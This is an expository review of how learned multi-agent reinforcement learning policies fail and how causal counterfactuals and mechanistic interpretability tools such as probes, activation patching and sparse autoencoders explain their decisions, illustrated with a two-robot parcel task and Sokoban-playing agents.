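# Causal explanation of learned multi-agent policies and the diagnosis of their failures

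## How teams of learned agents decide and fail

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots, vehicles or programs, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. When the agents cooperate as a team, training adjusts each one to raise a single numerical score for the whole group's performance. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, list robot fleets, transport, communication networks and power grids among the field's applications. When such a team fails, it is difficult to work out why each agent acted as it did and where the failure began, because each agent is typically a neural network, a large array of numbers with no written reasons. Most work on explaining learned behaviour has dealt with agents that act alone. Poupart, Beynier and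 Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called interpretability "anecdotal" in the multi-agent field.

### Learning a policy from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each step and takes an action. The environment then changes and returns a number, the reward. The standard model for a single agent that observes the full state of its environment is the Markov decision process. *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the discounted sum of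 its rewards is the return. Training aims for a high average return.

A policy is the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. For a very small task, it can be a table with one row per observation. In deep reinforcement learning, it is a neural network that takes the observation as a list of numbers, transforms it through layers of arithmetic with adjustable weights, and outputs a probability for each action.

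Many algorithms train a second network beside the policy. This is the critic, which estimates the future reward of a state, or of a state and the agents' actions. In the simple version that Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the critic V puts a value on the agent's history h before an action and on its history h′ afterwards. Training then computes

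δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h),

the amount by which the step, with its reward r, turned out better than the critic's estimate. The policy's weights ψ move accordingly:

ψ ← ψ + αγᵗ δ ∇log π(a | h).

Here ∇log π(a | h) is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action a more likely after the history h, α is the size of the step, and t is the time at which the agent acted. The update makes the action more likely in future if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative. A trained policy is the result of a great many such small updates, and any explanation of one of its actions has to come from later analysis.

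### Several agents with partial views

In a team, each agent usually sees only part of the situation, and the reward depends on what all of them do. The usual model for this is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In Amato's notation it is the tuple

⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

A small task illustrates the symbols. Two robots must get a parcel through one of two doors, left or right. Exactly one door is open, and it is equally likely to be either. One robot, the scout, sees which door is open and sends a one-word report. The other, the carrier, receives only the report and takes the parcel to the door it names. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

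| Symbol | Meaning | In the parcel task |
|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | scout and carrier |
| S | the states, with a distribution b₀ over starting states | left door open or right door open, 1/2 each |
| Aᵢ | the actions of agent i; a joint action a has one from every agent | scout: report left or right; carrier: go left or right; either can wait |
| T(s, a, s′) | probability that joint action a leads from state s to state s′ | the same door stays open throughout |
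| R(s, a) | the team's reward for joint action a in state s | 1 if the carrier goes to the open door, otherwise 0 |
| Oᵢ | the possible observations of agent i | scout: the open door; carrier: the report |
| O(a, s′, o) | probability of joint observation o after joint action a has led to s′ | sight and hearing are free of error |
| H | the horizon, or number of steps | 2: report, then move |
| γ | the discount factor | 1 |

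A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy πᵢ for each agent. A local policy maps the agent's own history hᵢ, its past actions and observations, to an action or to probabilities over actions. It cannot depend on anything that only a teammate has seen. In the parcel task, the scout names the open door with probability 0.9, whichever door that is, and the closed door otherwise. The scout's sight is perfect, so the error arises in its policy. The carrier's policy is deterministic: it goes left if it hears "left" and right if it hears "right". The parcel gets through exactly when the report is correct, so the joint policy has a value, or expected return, of 0.9.

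Messages in a Dec-POMDP can be ordinary actions that a teammate observes, so the model doesn't fix what the word "left" means. A scout that always named the closed door would work perfectly with a carrier that always went to the door not mentioned. If that carrier is paired with a scout that always names the open door, every episode fails, even though each policy belongs to a different perfect team. More generally, Amato notes that when several joint policies are equally good, the agents must all choose their parts from the same one.

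Exact solutions are infeasible for larger tasks. For four agents with four actions each, five possible observations and a history of ten steps, Amato counts about 2.6 × 10^23,517,968 deterministic joint policies. Nobody can check them all to find the best possible team and compare a learned one with it, so whether an agent's action was the best available usually has to be estimated.

### Central training, separate execution

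When agents learn together, each one's environment keeps changing because its teammates' policies are changing too. The most common remedy is to train with more information than the agents will have when they act. Training often takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm has access to every agent's observations and actions, and perhaps to the true state. A central critic takes this wider information as input, while each policy takes only its own agent's history. After training, each agent acts on its own policy without the critic.

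Two papers made the arrangement popular. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, trained one critic for the whole team. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, trained one critic for each agent and tried the method on a task much like that of the scout and the carrier. In this task, a speaker sees the colour of a target landmark, and a listener sees three coloured landmarks but does not know which is the target. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) describes a version in which the speaker chooses from three messages and the listener from five moves. Both agents in that version receive the same reward, the negative squared distance from the listener to the target.

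In the experiment by Lowe and colleagues, the listener reached the target 84% of the time when the agents were trained with central critics. Agents that learned separately did not master the task. In one such pair, the speaker sent the same message whatever the colour, and the listener went to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues think this probably happens because the training signal is inconsistent, since the speaker is penalised even for the right message if the listener moves the wrong way. Once a pair has settled into this pattern, neither agent can do much better by changing alone, because the listener learns nothing from a constant message and the speaker cannot help a listener that ignores every message.

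A trained central critic can help diagnose failures because it estimates how the team's prospects depend on everyone's actions, but its reliability depends partly on its inputs. Amato warns that a critic that takes only the true state as input is biased when the agents have partial views. In the Dec-Tiger problem, a standard test case, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and each agent can listen, with some chance of mishearing, or open a door. A state-based critic can output only two values, one for each position of the tiger. It therefore assigns no worth to listening, although hearing the tiger on the left ten times in a row makes the choice of door far safer. A critic that takes both the state and the agents' histories as input avoids this bias.

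### Interventions and counterfactuals

On the causal view, explaining an outcome means comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. An intervention sets a variable, such as one agent's action, to a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. A counterfactual describes how a particular case that has already occurred would have gone if something had been different.

Deng and colleagues use scurvy among sailors to distinguish observations, interventions and counterfactuals. The rate of scurvy among sailors who happen to eat fruit is an observation, and those sailors may differ from the rest in other ways. Making every sailor eat fruit is an intervention, and researchers can measure the resulting rate of scurvy. Whether a particular sailor who ate meat and fell ill would have stayed healthy on fruit is a counterfactual question. No one can collect data on it directly, because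 that sailor ate meat.

The parcel task gives a different number for each. In episodes where the carrier goes right, the parcel gets through 9 times in 10, because the carrier goes right only after hearing "right". If the carrier is forced to go right in every episode, whatever it hears, the success rate falls to 1/2, the chance that the right door is open. For a single episode in which the right door was open but the scout reported left and the carrier went left, going right would certainly have got the parcel through.

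Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give a procedure for working out what would have happened in an episode if one action had been different. It keeps the outcome of every chance event fixed, replaces the action, and simulates the rest of the episode. They also point out that a Dec-POMDP alone is not enough to do this, because it specifies the probabilities of what may follow an action but not how the chance events of a particular episode would have played out after a different action.

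The gap appears when we ask whether the same episode would have ended well if the left door had been open instead. If the scout's error is a slip that reverses whatever it saw, it would have reported "right" and the team would have failed again. If chance acts separately on the scout's response to each door, its error about the right door has no bearing on what it would have reported about the left, and the team would have succeeded with probability 0.9. Both accounts fit a scout that is correct 9 times in 10, and further episodes could never distinguish them because only one door is open at a time. Answering the question requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that determines each variable from its causes and a noise term.

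### Why a failure is hard to place

A shared reward does not come divided up. When the parcel fails to arrive, the return is 0 for the scout and 0 for the carrier. *COSAC* (2026), which deals with teams whose agents act in sequence, calls the assignment of credit from such a reward "underdetermined". Learning algorithms get round this by constructing a separate signal for each agent. Foerster and colleagues take the critic's value Q for what the team did and subtract the average value over the actions the agent might have taken, with its teammates' actions held fixed:

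Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ, and a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of the others.

With an exact critic, this method scores the scout's report in the failed episode at 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, because the report led to no reward and the scout's policy earns 0.9 on average from the same state. The carrier's move scores 0 − 0 = 0, because its policy always goes left after hearing "left", so the average includes no other move. These scores are sound as a training signal, but as a diagnosis the carrier's zero would suggest that its move made no difference, when going right would have delivered the parcel. The method is also "counterfactual" in a looser sense than the one above, since the critic gives average values from a state and does not replay one episode with its random events held fixed.

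Other algorithms split the team's value into one part per agent, but these parts are no easier to interpret. Amato notes that in the simplest such method, which adds the parts together, a part need not estimate any actual return and can be an arbitrary number within the sum. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) observes that most methods handle credit inside the learning algorithm. A team in operation need not keep any of these signals.

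Even an agent that learns as though it were alone receives observations and rewards that depend on what all the agents do. One agent's error can therefore reach a second agent as an ordinary-looking observation. The second agent has no way to tell that the observation is wrong, and may respond to it exactly as it was trained to. Training can make this worse because most successful methods assume that agents reliably carry out their actions. According to *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025), this assumption leaves learned teams highly vulnerable when one agent malfunctions. The paper proposes adding an agent during training that learns which team member to disable, and when, to disrupt coordination most.

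Shefin and colleagues found that the first agent to behave abnormally may be the one most sensitive to a teammate's earlier error, so the order in which problems appear does not reliably identify their cause. The team's total reward can also hide that one policy has become unstable. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of teams of language models, describes a similar problem in which errors go unnoticed when they arise, then spread and build up through later exchanges until the whole system fails.

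### One failed episode

The parcel task has none of these complications. In the failed episode, the right-hand door is open. The scout observes this but reports "left". The carrier receives the message and goes left, and the parcel does not get through. Even with every step recorded, "why did the team fail?" can mean several different questions.

A team's failure raises five questions. The first is why each agent acted as it did, meaning what in its observation or its network produced the scout's word "left" or the carrier's move to the left. The second is whether each action was justified by the information the agent had. The carrier went to a closed door, but it was relying on a report that is correct 9 times in 10. The third is how much each agent mattered to the team, for example how much worse the team would do over many episodes without the scout. The fourth is what caused this particular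 failure, given that a different report or a different move would have prevented it. The fifth is where the fault lay, which depends on the standard used. If the designers accept one wrong report in ten, the scout may not have violated their standard.

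## Causal explanation of a policy

A causal explanation of the failed delivery identifies what would have had to be different for the parcel to get through. To work this out for learned agents, researchers write the agents and their environment as a structural causal model. Deng and colleagues define such a model by a set of variables of interest V, a set of noise variables U, a set of functions F and a probability distribution P(U) over the noise. Each variable of interest gets its value from an equation

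Vⱼ = fⱼ(paⱼ, uⱼ),

where paⱼ stands for the values of its direct causes and uⱼ for its noise. All chance enters through the noise, so once every noise term has a value, the equations determine everything else. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant.

Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) wrote a Dec-POMDP with fixed policies in this form. Each variable in the table below has its own equation and, at every step, an independent noise term.

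| Variable | Direct causes, besides noise | In the parcel task |
|---|---|---|
| State | previous state and joint action | the open door and the scout's last report |
| Observations | current state | the scout sees the door; the carrier hears the report |
| An agent's information state, or what it retains of its past | its previous information state, last action and new observation | whatever the agent has just observed |
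| An agent's action | its information state | the scout names the open door if its noise, a random number between 0 and 1, is at most 0.9, and otherwise the closed door; the carrier goes to the door it heard |

A neural network fits easily into this scheme. Its weights are fixed after training, so the network and the random draw that turns its probabilities into an action together form the equation for the agent's action. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that such a model always exists, because an earlier proof for single agents extends to teams.

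### Computing a counterfactual

The standard procedure comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who called its steps abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means inferring from the recorded episode which values the noise could have had, and how probable each of them is. The action step is the intervention. For the prediction, one solves the changed equations again with the inferred noise. In symbols,

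P(Yₓ = y | e) = Σᵤ P(u | e) · 1[Yₓ(u) = y].

Here e is the record of the episode, and Yₓ(u) is the outcome that the equations give for noise u when the variable X has the value x. The last factor is 1 if that outcome is y and 0 if it isn't.

In the failed delivery, the scout named the closed door, so its noise must have been above 0.9. If we keep that noise, set the carrier's move to "right" and solve the equations again, the parcel arrives. It also arrives if we set the scout's report to "right" instead. Both what-if answers are certain because no chance event comes after the change. Deciding which of the two actions, if either, caused the failure requires a definition of actual cause.

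This suggests an argument that learned policies can be explained causally, however complicated their networks are. According to the argument, any team with fixed policies has a structural causal model, which can be used to answer what-if questions about a recorded episode. These answers would explain what the team did, since explaining an outcome means showing what it depended on. The model certainly exists, but there are serious objections to the rest of the argument.

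### Models that fit the same data and disagree

Suppose an agent can take action A or action B, and each succeeds half the time. In one episode the agent took A and failed. Whether B would have succeeded in that episode depends on how the random outcomes of the two actions are correlated.

| How luck works | Both would succeed | Only A | Only B | Neither | Chance that B would have succeeded, given that A failed |
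|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw affects A and B alike | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and B have separate draws | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| One draw affects A and B in opposite ways | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, A and B each succeed half the time. Each episode shows the result of only one action, so an experimenter could try both actions a million times without learning which row is right. The two accounts of the scout's error, as a slip that reverses whatever it saw or as independent chance at each door, also differed in a way that such trials can't detect.

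The disagreement is not always this wide. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derived formulas for the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model can give. If A fails with probability q and B succeeds with probability p, the chance that B would have succeeded after A failed lies between

max(0, (p + q − 1)/q) and min(1, p/q).

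With p and q both at 0.5, the range is 0 to 1. If A fails 90% of the time and B succeeds 95% of the time, the range is only 0.94 to 1. The ambiguity is therefore greatest when the outcome depends mostly on chance, and it disappears if the environment and the policies are deterministic.

### Assumptions that remove the ambiguity

To get a single answer, we have to assume how the noise works. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows how arbitrary that assumption can be. In its example, an action has four possible outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. An alternative action would change these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. One way to draw an outcome is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into four segments, each as long as one outcome's probability, and pick a random point.

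Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the outcomes lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5, and under the alternative action the same point gives outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the point gives outcome 4 instead, even though the probabilities are the same in both orders. Outcome 3 is also a strange answer, because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 just as likely.

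Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that excludes such answers. Let pᵢ be the probability of the outcome that occurred and pⱼ the probability of another outcome, and let p′ᵢ and p′ⱼ be their probabilities under the alternative action. If

p′ᵢ/pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ/pⱼ,

then outcome j would not have occurred instead. In other words, the result can switch to j only if the alternative action favours j more than it favours what actually happened.

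The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each possible outcome j its own noise number, gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), where uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1. The outcome with the largest log pⱼ + gⱼ occurs. A counterfactual keeps the noise numbers and changes the probabilities. Actions A and B have the same probabilities, so the same outcome occurs under both, and the chance that B would have succeeded is 0.

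Stability is an assumption that no data can test. When the only outcomes are success and failure, it always gives the alternative action the lowest chance of success that the data allow. For example, if A succeeds half the time and B three quarters of the time, the chance that B would have succeeded after A failed lies between 0.5 and 1, and stability makes it 0.5. An investigator who relies on this assumption will therefore tend to find that fewer failures were avoidable.

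With more than two outcomes, stability alone no longer determines a single answer, and the Gumbel-max model's choice can look odd. In an example by Lally and colleagues, an observed step led to state 1 but had a 0.3 probability of leading to state 2. From a different starting state, the probability of reaching state 2 is 0.6. The Gumbel-max counterfactual raises this to 0.65, even though the observed step could have led to state 2 and did not.

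Oberst and Sontag used their model to look for flaws in a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They simulated 1,000 patients under a good policy, removed glucose levels and diabetes from the data, and computed a new policy, in the form of a table, from what remained. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the old one, although it was much worse. The counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic on average, but it could be broken down by patient. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. The model was wrong about one such patient because it left out glucose. The patient's full record showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. A counterfactual can therefore be a useful prompt for investigation even when it should not be accepted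 as an explanation.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses a different assumption, noise monotonicity. Each variable's possible values are ranked, and for any fixed direct causes, a larger noise value must never produce a lower-ranked value: if u₁ < u₂, then f(pa, u₁) ≤ f(pa, u₂). An episode with luck at the 30th percentile under one action therefore has luck at the 30th percentile under any other. The paper proves that every multi-agent Markov decision process, in which all agents see the full state, has such a model for any choice of ranking. Together with independent noise, the assumption gives a single value for every counterfactual probability, and in the case of A and B that value is again 0.

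Noise monotonicity requires a ranking of the outcomes. Failure and success have a natural order, but a robot's moves up, down and straight ahead do not. In Oberst and Sontag's example with four outcomes, both ways of laying them along the line satisfy noise monotonicity, each for its own ranking, and they give different answers. Triantafyllou and colleagues compared wrong rankings with the known correct one in a simulation of six agents that moved through a graph under policies specified by hand. Some wrong rankings led to large errors in the estimated effects of actions. Reversing the correct ranking did little harm, as one would expect, because a complete reversal still pairs the same outcomes with each other.

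If the episode took place in a simulator, one can compute the counterfactual more directly by saving the random seed, the number from which the program generates all its random draws, then changing the action and running the episode again. This removes the need to infer the noise, and the answer is exact for that program. However, many models that turn random numbers into events fit the same probabilities, and the programmer may have chosen this one for convenience. Programs commonly divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each outcome, with lengths equal to the probabilities, and select the outcome whose segment contains a random number. The segments follow the order in which the code lists the outcomes, so rearranging that list can change a counterfactual without changing any probability.

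A replay can also fail if the new action makes the program draw more or fewer random numbers than before, because later events then receive numbers that originally went to other events. Programmers can prevent this by giving each variable a separate supply of random numbers for each step. Neither the replay nor this fix helps with a real robot in a warehouse, because there is no seed to save.

Lally and colleagues report the whole range of answers instead of choosing a model, but they add two restrictions to exclude implausible models. The first is counterfactual stability, and the second is that an outcome that occurred cannot become less likely in the counterfactual, while one that was possible but did not occur cannot become more likely. In a fairly predictable grid world, these restrictions reduced the average width of the range from 0.10 to 0.08. In a version with more random moves,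 they reduced it from 0.65 to 0.55. Wide ranges compound over successive steps, so a long episode in a random environment may have no informative answer.

The 2025 method takes the environment's probabilities as known, but researchers often estimate them from limited data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the ranges to also cover errors in those estimates. Its method then searches for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a better result under every remaining model. When such a set exists, it is about as firm an answer as one can get to how an agent could have avoided a failure. So far the method works for single agents with finitely many states.

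The ambiguity affects only questions about particular episodes. Repeated trials can establish B's success rate without any assumption about the noise, but they don't show whether B would have succeeded in the episode that failed.

### Variables that people can understand

Even a correct answer to a what-if question may explain nothing to a person. A policy network may take hundreds of numbers as input, and knowing that the agent would have turned left if the 212th number had been slightly smaller is of little use. A useful explanation has to connect the model to things that people recognise. Researchers have done this by choosing meaningful variables by hand and by learning a summary from data.

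In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) chose the variables by hand. Their main example is an agent that plays a reduced version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables, such as the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks. They drew a graph of which variable influences which, labelled each arrow with the action that produces the influence, and called the result an action influence model. While the agent trained, they fitted an equation for each arrow by regression on the agent's recorded experience.

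To explain why the agent took an action, the method follows the arrows from that action to the reward. It reports only the variable that the action changes directly and the variables just before the reward. If a user asks why the agent didn't take another action, the method compares the chains for the two actions. One question was why the agent had built supply depots and not barracks. The answer was that having more supply depots was more desirable, given the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. The method based this answer on comparing the one depot the agent had with the three that the model gave for the situation in which the agent would have chosen barracks.

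Madumal and colleagues tested whether the learned equations could predict an agent's next action in six tasks. With linear regression, accuracy was 95% in StarCraft II and 84% in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart. It was only 57% for a two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the method could not handle well.

They then ran a study with 120 people, recruited online and divided evenly among four groups. Participants watched five short clips of the StarCraft II agent, and those in three of the groups could ask for explanations. Afterwards they watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

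| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| More detailed action influence model | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants given the standard action influence explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or a list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). The more detailed version did not differ significantly from either. Always answering "I don't know" would have scored 8, so participants who saw only the game had learned very little about the agent. The causal explanations gave participants a modest advantage but did not significantly increase their trust in the agent.

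This is good evidence that causal explanations in familiar terms can help people predict a learned agent. The weak point is the graph, because if the researchers leave out an influence that the agent exploits, more data won't recover it. Training only fits the equations for arrows already in the graph. The equations also describe how actions change the game, and the method assumes that the agent acts to bring about those changes, without examining the policy's own computation.

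Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain a trained policy without a hand-drawn graph. They add a small random shift to each of the policy's actions and record how the total reward changes. From many such episodes, they learn a model with only two variables: the total reward Y and a single cause Z, which summarises all the states and actions of an episode. In this model, Y = αZ + noise. A function τ computes Z from the episode, and another function ω converts the shifts in the actions into a shift in Z.

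The small model should respond to interventions as the full system does. Shifting the actions and then summarising the episode should give the same distribution as summarising it first and then shifting Z. To keep Z readable, Kekić and colleagues build τ by adding up one contribution for each variable at each time step. They can then draw a map for each variable showing which values go with high or low reward at each moment.

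A flexible summary raises the worry that many different ones might fit equally well, each with its own explanation. Kekić and colleagues proved that this cannot happen under certain conditions:

- The noise in the full system is additive, and the noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards.
- The noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero, as is the case for normally distributed noise.
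- The cause has some effect on the reward, so α is not 0.
- A summary exists that matches the full system exactly under every possible shift.

The summary is then unique up to multiplying it by a constant or adding a constant. The proof starts with two exact summaries. Both must predict the same average reward for every shift, so their difference must average to zero wherever the shift moves the noise. Given the condition on the Fourier transform, this is possible only if the difference is zero everywhere.

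The method found the exact summary in tests on ten artificial systems built to have one. The theorem offers less assurance for actual policies, because it requires shifts of every size in both states and actions, while the experiments with trained policies used a finite number of shifts in the actions only. Kekić and colleagues conjecture that when the shifts do not cover the full range, infinitely many summaries may satisfy their basic training objective. They added a term that favours a normally distributed Z, partly to guard against this. A given robot task is also not guaranteed to have an exact summary.

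The method nevertheless found real faults in neural-network policies. In the first task, which was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, one policy earned more when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung counterclockwise, although the task is symmetric. A direct comparison of average rewards confirmed the bias. An earlier version of the method, which allowed only linear summaries, had missed it. A second policy let the pendulum tip over to one side at the top and then pushed it through a full turn instead of holding it steady. According to the learned map, torque in the other direction would have raised the reward.

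In the other task, a simulated robot arm returned table tennis balls to a target on the far side of the table. The maps linked low reward to swinging the arm forward too early. They also indicated that the policy had more trouble with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. The positions of 400 missed balls relative to the racket supported the findings about the ball's path.

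To produce these explanations, Kekić and colleagues ran ten million episodes per task, 100 with each of 100,000 different sets of shifts. For table tennis, that is roughly a billion simulated steps, compared with the three million used to train the policy. They did not test whether the maps help other people understand or repair a policy. Their results describe a policy's typical weaknesses but do not determine why it failed in a particular episode.

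*CausalXRL* (2026) uses cause-and-effect graphs to explain both an agent's overall strategy and its specific decisions. Unlike Madumal and colleagues' method, it learns the causal structure. The paper reports that the graphs were faithful to the agents' behaviour in benchmark tasks. Experienced players who used the method on an agent for the strategy game MicroRTS found it useful for inspecting high-level strategies. Their opinion is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the prediction scores in the StarCraft II study.

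The methods of Madumal and colleagues, Kekić and colleagues, and *CausalXRL* explain single agents. A structural causal model can describe a whole team, but the experiments with these methods don't show that the readable explanations built on such models work for teams. CEMA, which explains driving decisions by simulating alternatives, takes other vehicles into account.

One could apply a single-agent method to a team by treating the teammates as part of the environment. For the carrier in the parcel task, an action influence graph would then lead from "go left" to the parcel's arrival at the left door and on to the reward. The graph would explain well enough why the carrier goes left when it hears "left", but the scout's wrong report would appear only as bad luck. If researchers instead shifted the actions of both robots and learned one summary for the pair, the summary would combine both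 robots' contributions to the result in a single number.

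## Mechanistic explanation of a policy

A structural causal model of a team treats each policy network as part of a single equation that turns an observation into an action. A mechanistic explanation describes how the network's weights and activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) produce its output. Both kinds of explanation rely on interventions. For a causal explanation of the failed delivery, an investigator changes a robot's action and checks whether the parcel arrives. A mechanistic explanation requires changing activations inside a robot's network and checking whether its action changes.

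Suppose the scout's policy is a neural network. In the failed episode, it gave the correct word, "right", a probability of 0.9, but a random draw then picked "left". The activations were the same as in any successful episode with the right door open, so inspecting them can't explain why the scout sent the wrong word in this episode. Inspection could explain why the network gives the wrong word a probability of 0.1, which a designer would need to know to repair the policy.

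### Tools for looking inside a network

A linear probe tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. For the scout, an investigator would run many episodes, record the activations g of one layer and label each record with the door that was open. The probe computes a score for each label k,

lₖ = wₖ · g,

and training adjusts the weights wₖ until the correct label usually gets the highest score. If the probe also works on new episodes, the layer contains the information in a form that simple arithmetic can extract. The network may still make no use of it. Even an untrained network passes on some of what is in its input, so researchers compare the probe with one trained on the raw observation or on an untrained network.

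Activation patching tests which information the network uses. The investigator runs the network on one input, such as an open left door, and saves the activations. The investigator then runs it with the right door open and overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. If the probability of the word "left" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, that component carries the information about the door to the output. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) expresses this in Pearl's notation for interventions. The patched output is M(x | do(c = c\*)), where M is the network, x the input, c the component's activation and c\* the value copied in. Testing k components on n inputs takes on the order of nk runs, so researchers often use attribution patching, a linear estimate that takes less computation.

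*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that patching can mislead because the copied value may not fit the rest of the run, or because several parts of the network may do the same job, so that changing one has little effect. The book recommends looking for a combination of results: patching a part restores the behaviour, removing the part destroys the behaviour, replacing the part with something simpler preserves the behaviour, and the effect carries over to new examples.

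Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the agent is running:

g′ = g + αw.

The vector w can come from a probe, and α sets the strength. If adding the probe's vector for "left door open" makes the scout report "left", the network uses something close to what the probe detected.

Probes only find what the investigator thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the policy's activations, can suggest candidates. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies one to robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Such a policy represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of several quantities. The autoencoder's encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers f(x), almost all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from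 the list. A typical training objective is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|,

where a larger λ leaves fewer numbers active. Ideally, each number, or feature, then follows one quantity, such as the gripper's movement.

Researchers must still label each feature and check that the label is accurate. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a game-playing agent, measures how often a human concept applies when a given feature is active. It also trains the autoencoder to reproduce the agent's scores for its possible actions, which helps keep the features relevant to the policy's choices. Sparse autoencoders are not always worth the extra effort. In evaluations cited in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), their features did not consistently outperform simple linear methods on probing tasks.

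Circuit discovery is the search for the connected parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour. Researchers can do this by hand, locating components, interpreting their roles and testing the resulting hypothesis. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also describes an automated method, ACDC, which repeatedly removes the connections that affect the output least when patched and returns the remaining connections as the circuit.

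### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The most detailed mechanistic explanations of deep reinforcement learning policies are of agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The agents use DRC, a recurrent network that keeps a memory from one step to the next. It runs its three layers three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 grids of numbers, called channels, that match the layout of the board. The agents learn from reward alone and have no built-in search procedure or model of the game. Yet they solve more levels when forced to wait before moving, as one would expect if they used the time to plan.

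Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans directly in the agent's activations. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or "never" if it would not do so again. Other probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Each probe used only the 32 activations at the square's position in one layer, and it far outperformed a probe that used the same square of the raw observation.

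When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they sometimes changed after running into an obstacle. The decoded plans often contained errors, such as a missing arrow, but later steps nearly always corrected them.

To test whether the agent acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it never chose by default. The edits targeted the agent's own path in 200 levels and a box's path in another 200.

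| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are strong evidence that the activations guide behaviour, especially in the third layer. The success rates of the random vectors had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some of these vectors must also have diverted the agent fairly often, which shows why a control is necessary.

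The same method explained a failure. In another 200 levels, a box stood next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with a second box and target at the far end. The agent pushed the first box straight onto its target, blocked the corridor and failed every level. When forced to wait first, it solved most of them. Plans decoded in similar levels suggest that the agent moved before its planned route, which grew back from the far end, had reached the entrance. Bush and colleagues added a vector that marked the entrance as a square the agent would step onto, or one that directed the first box out of the way. With suitable settings, these edits let the agent solve levels without waiting.

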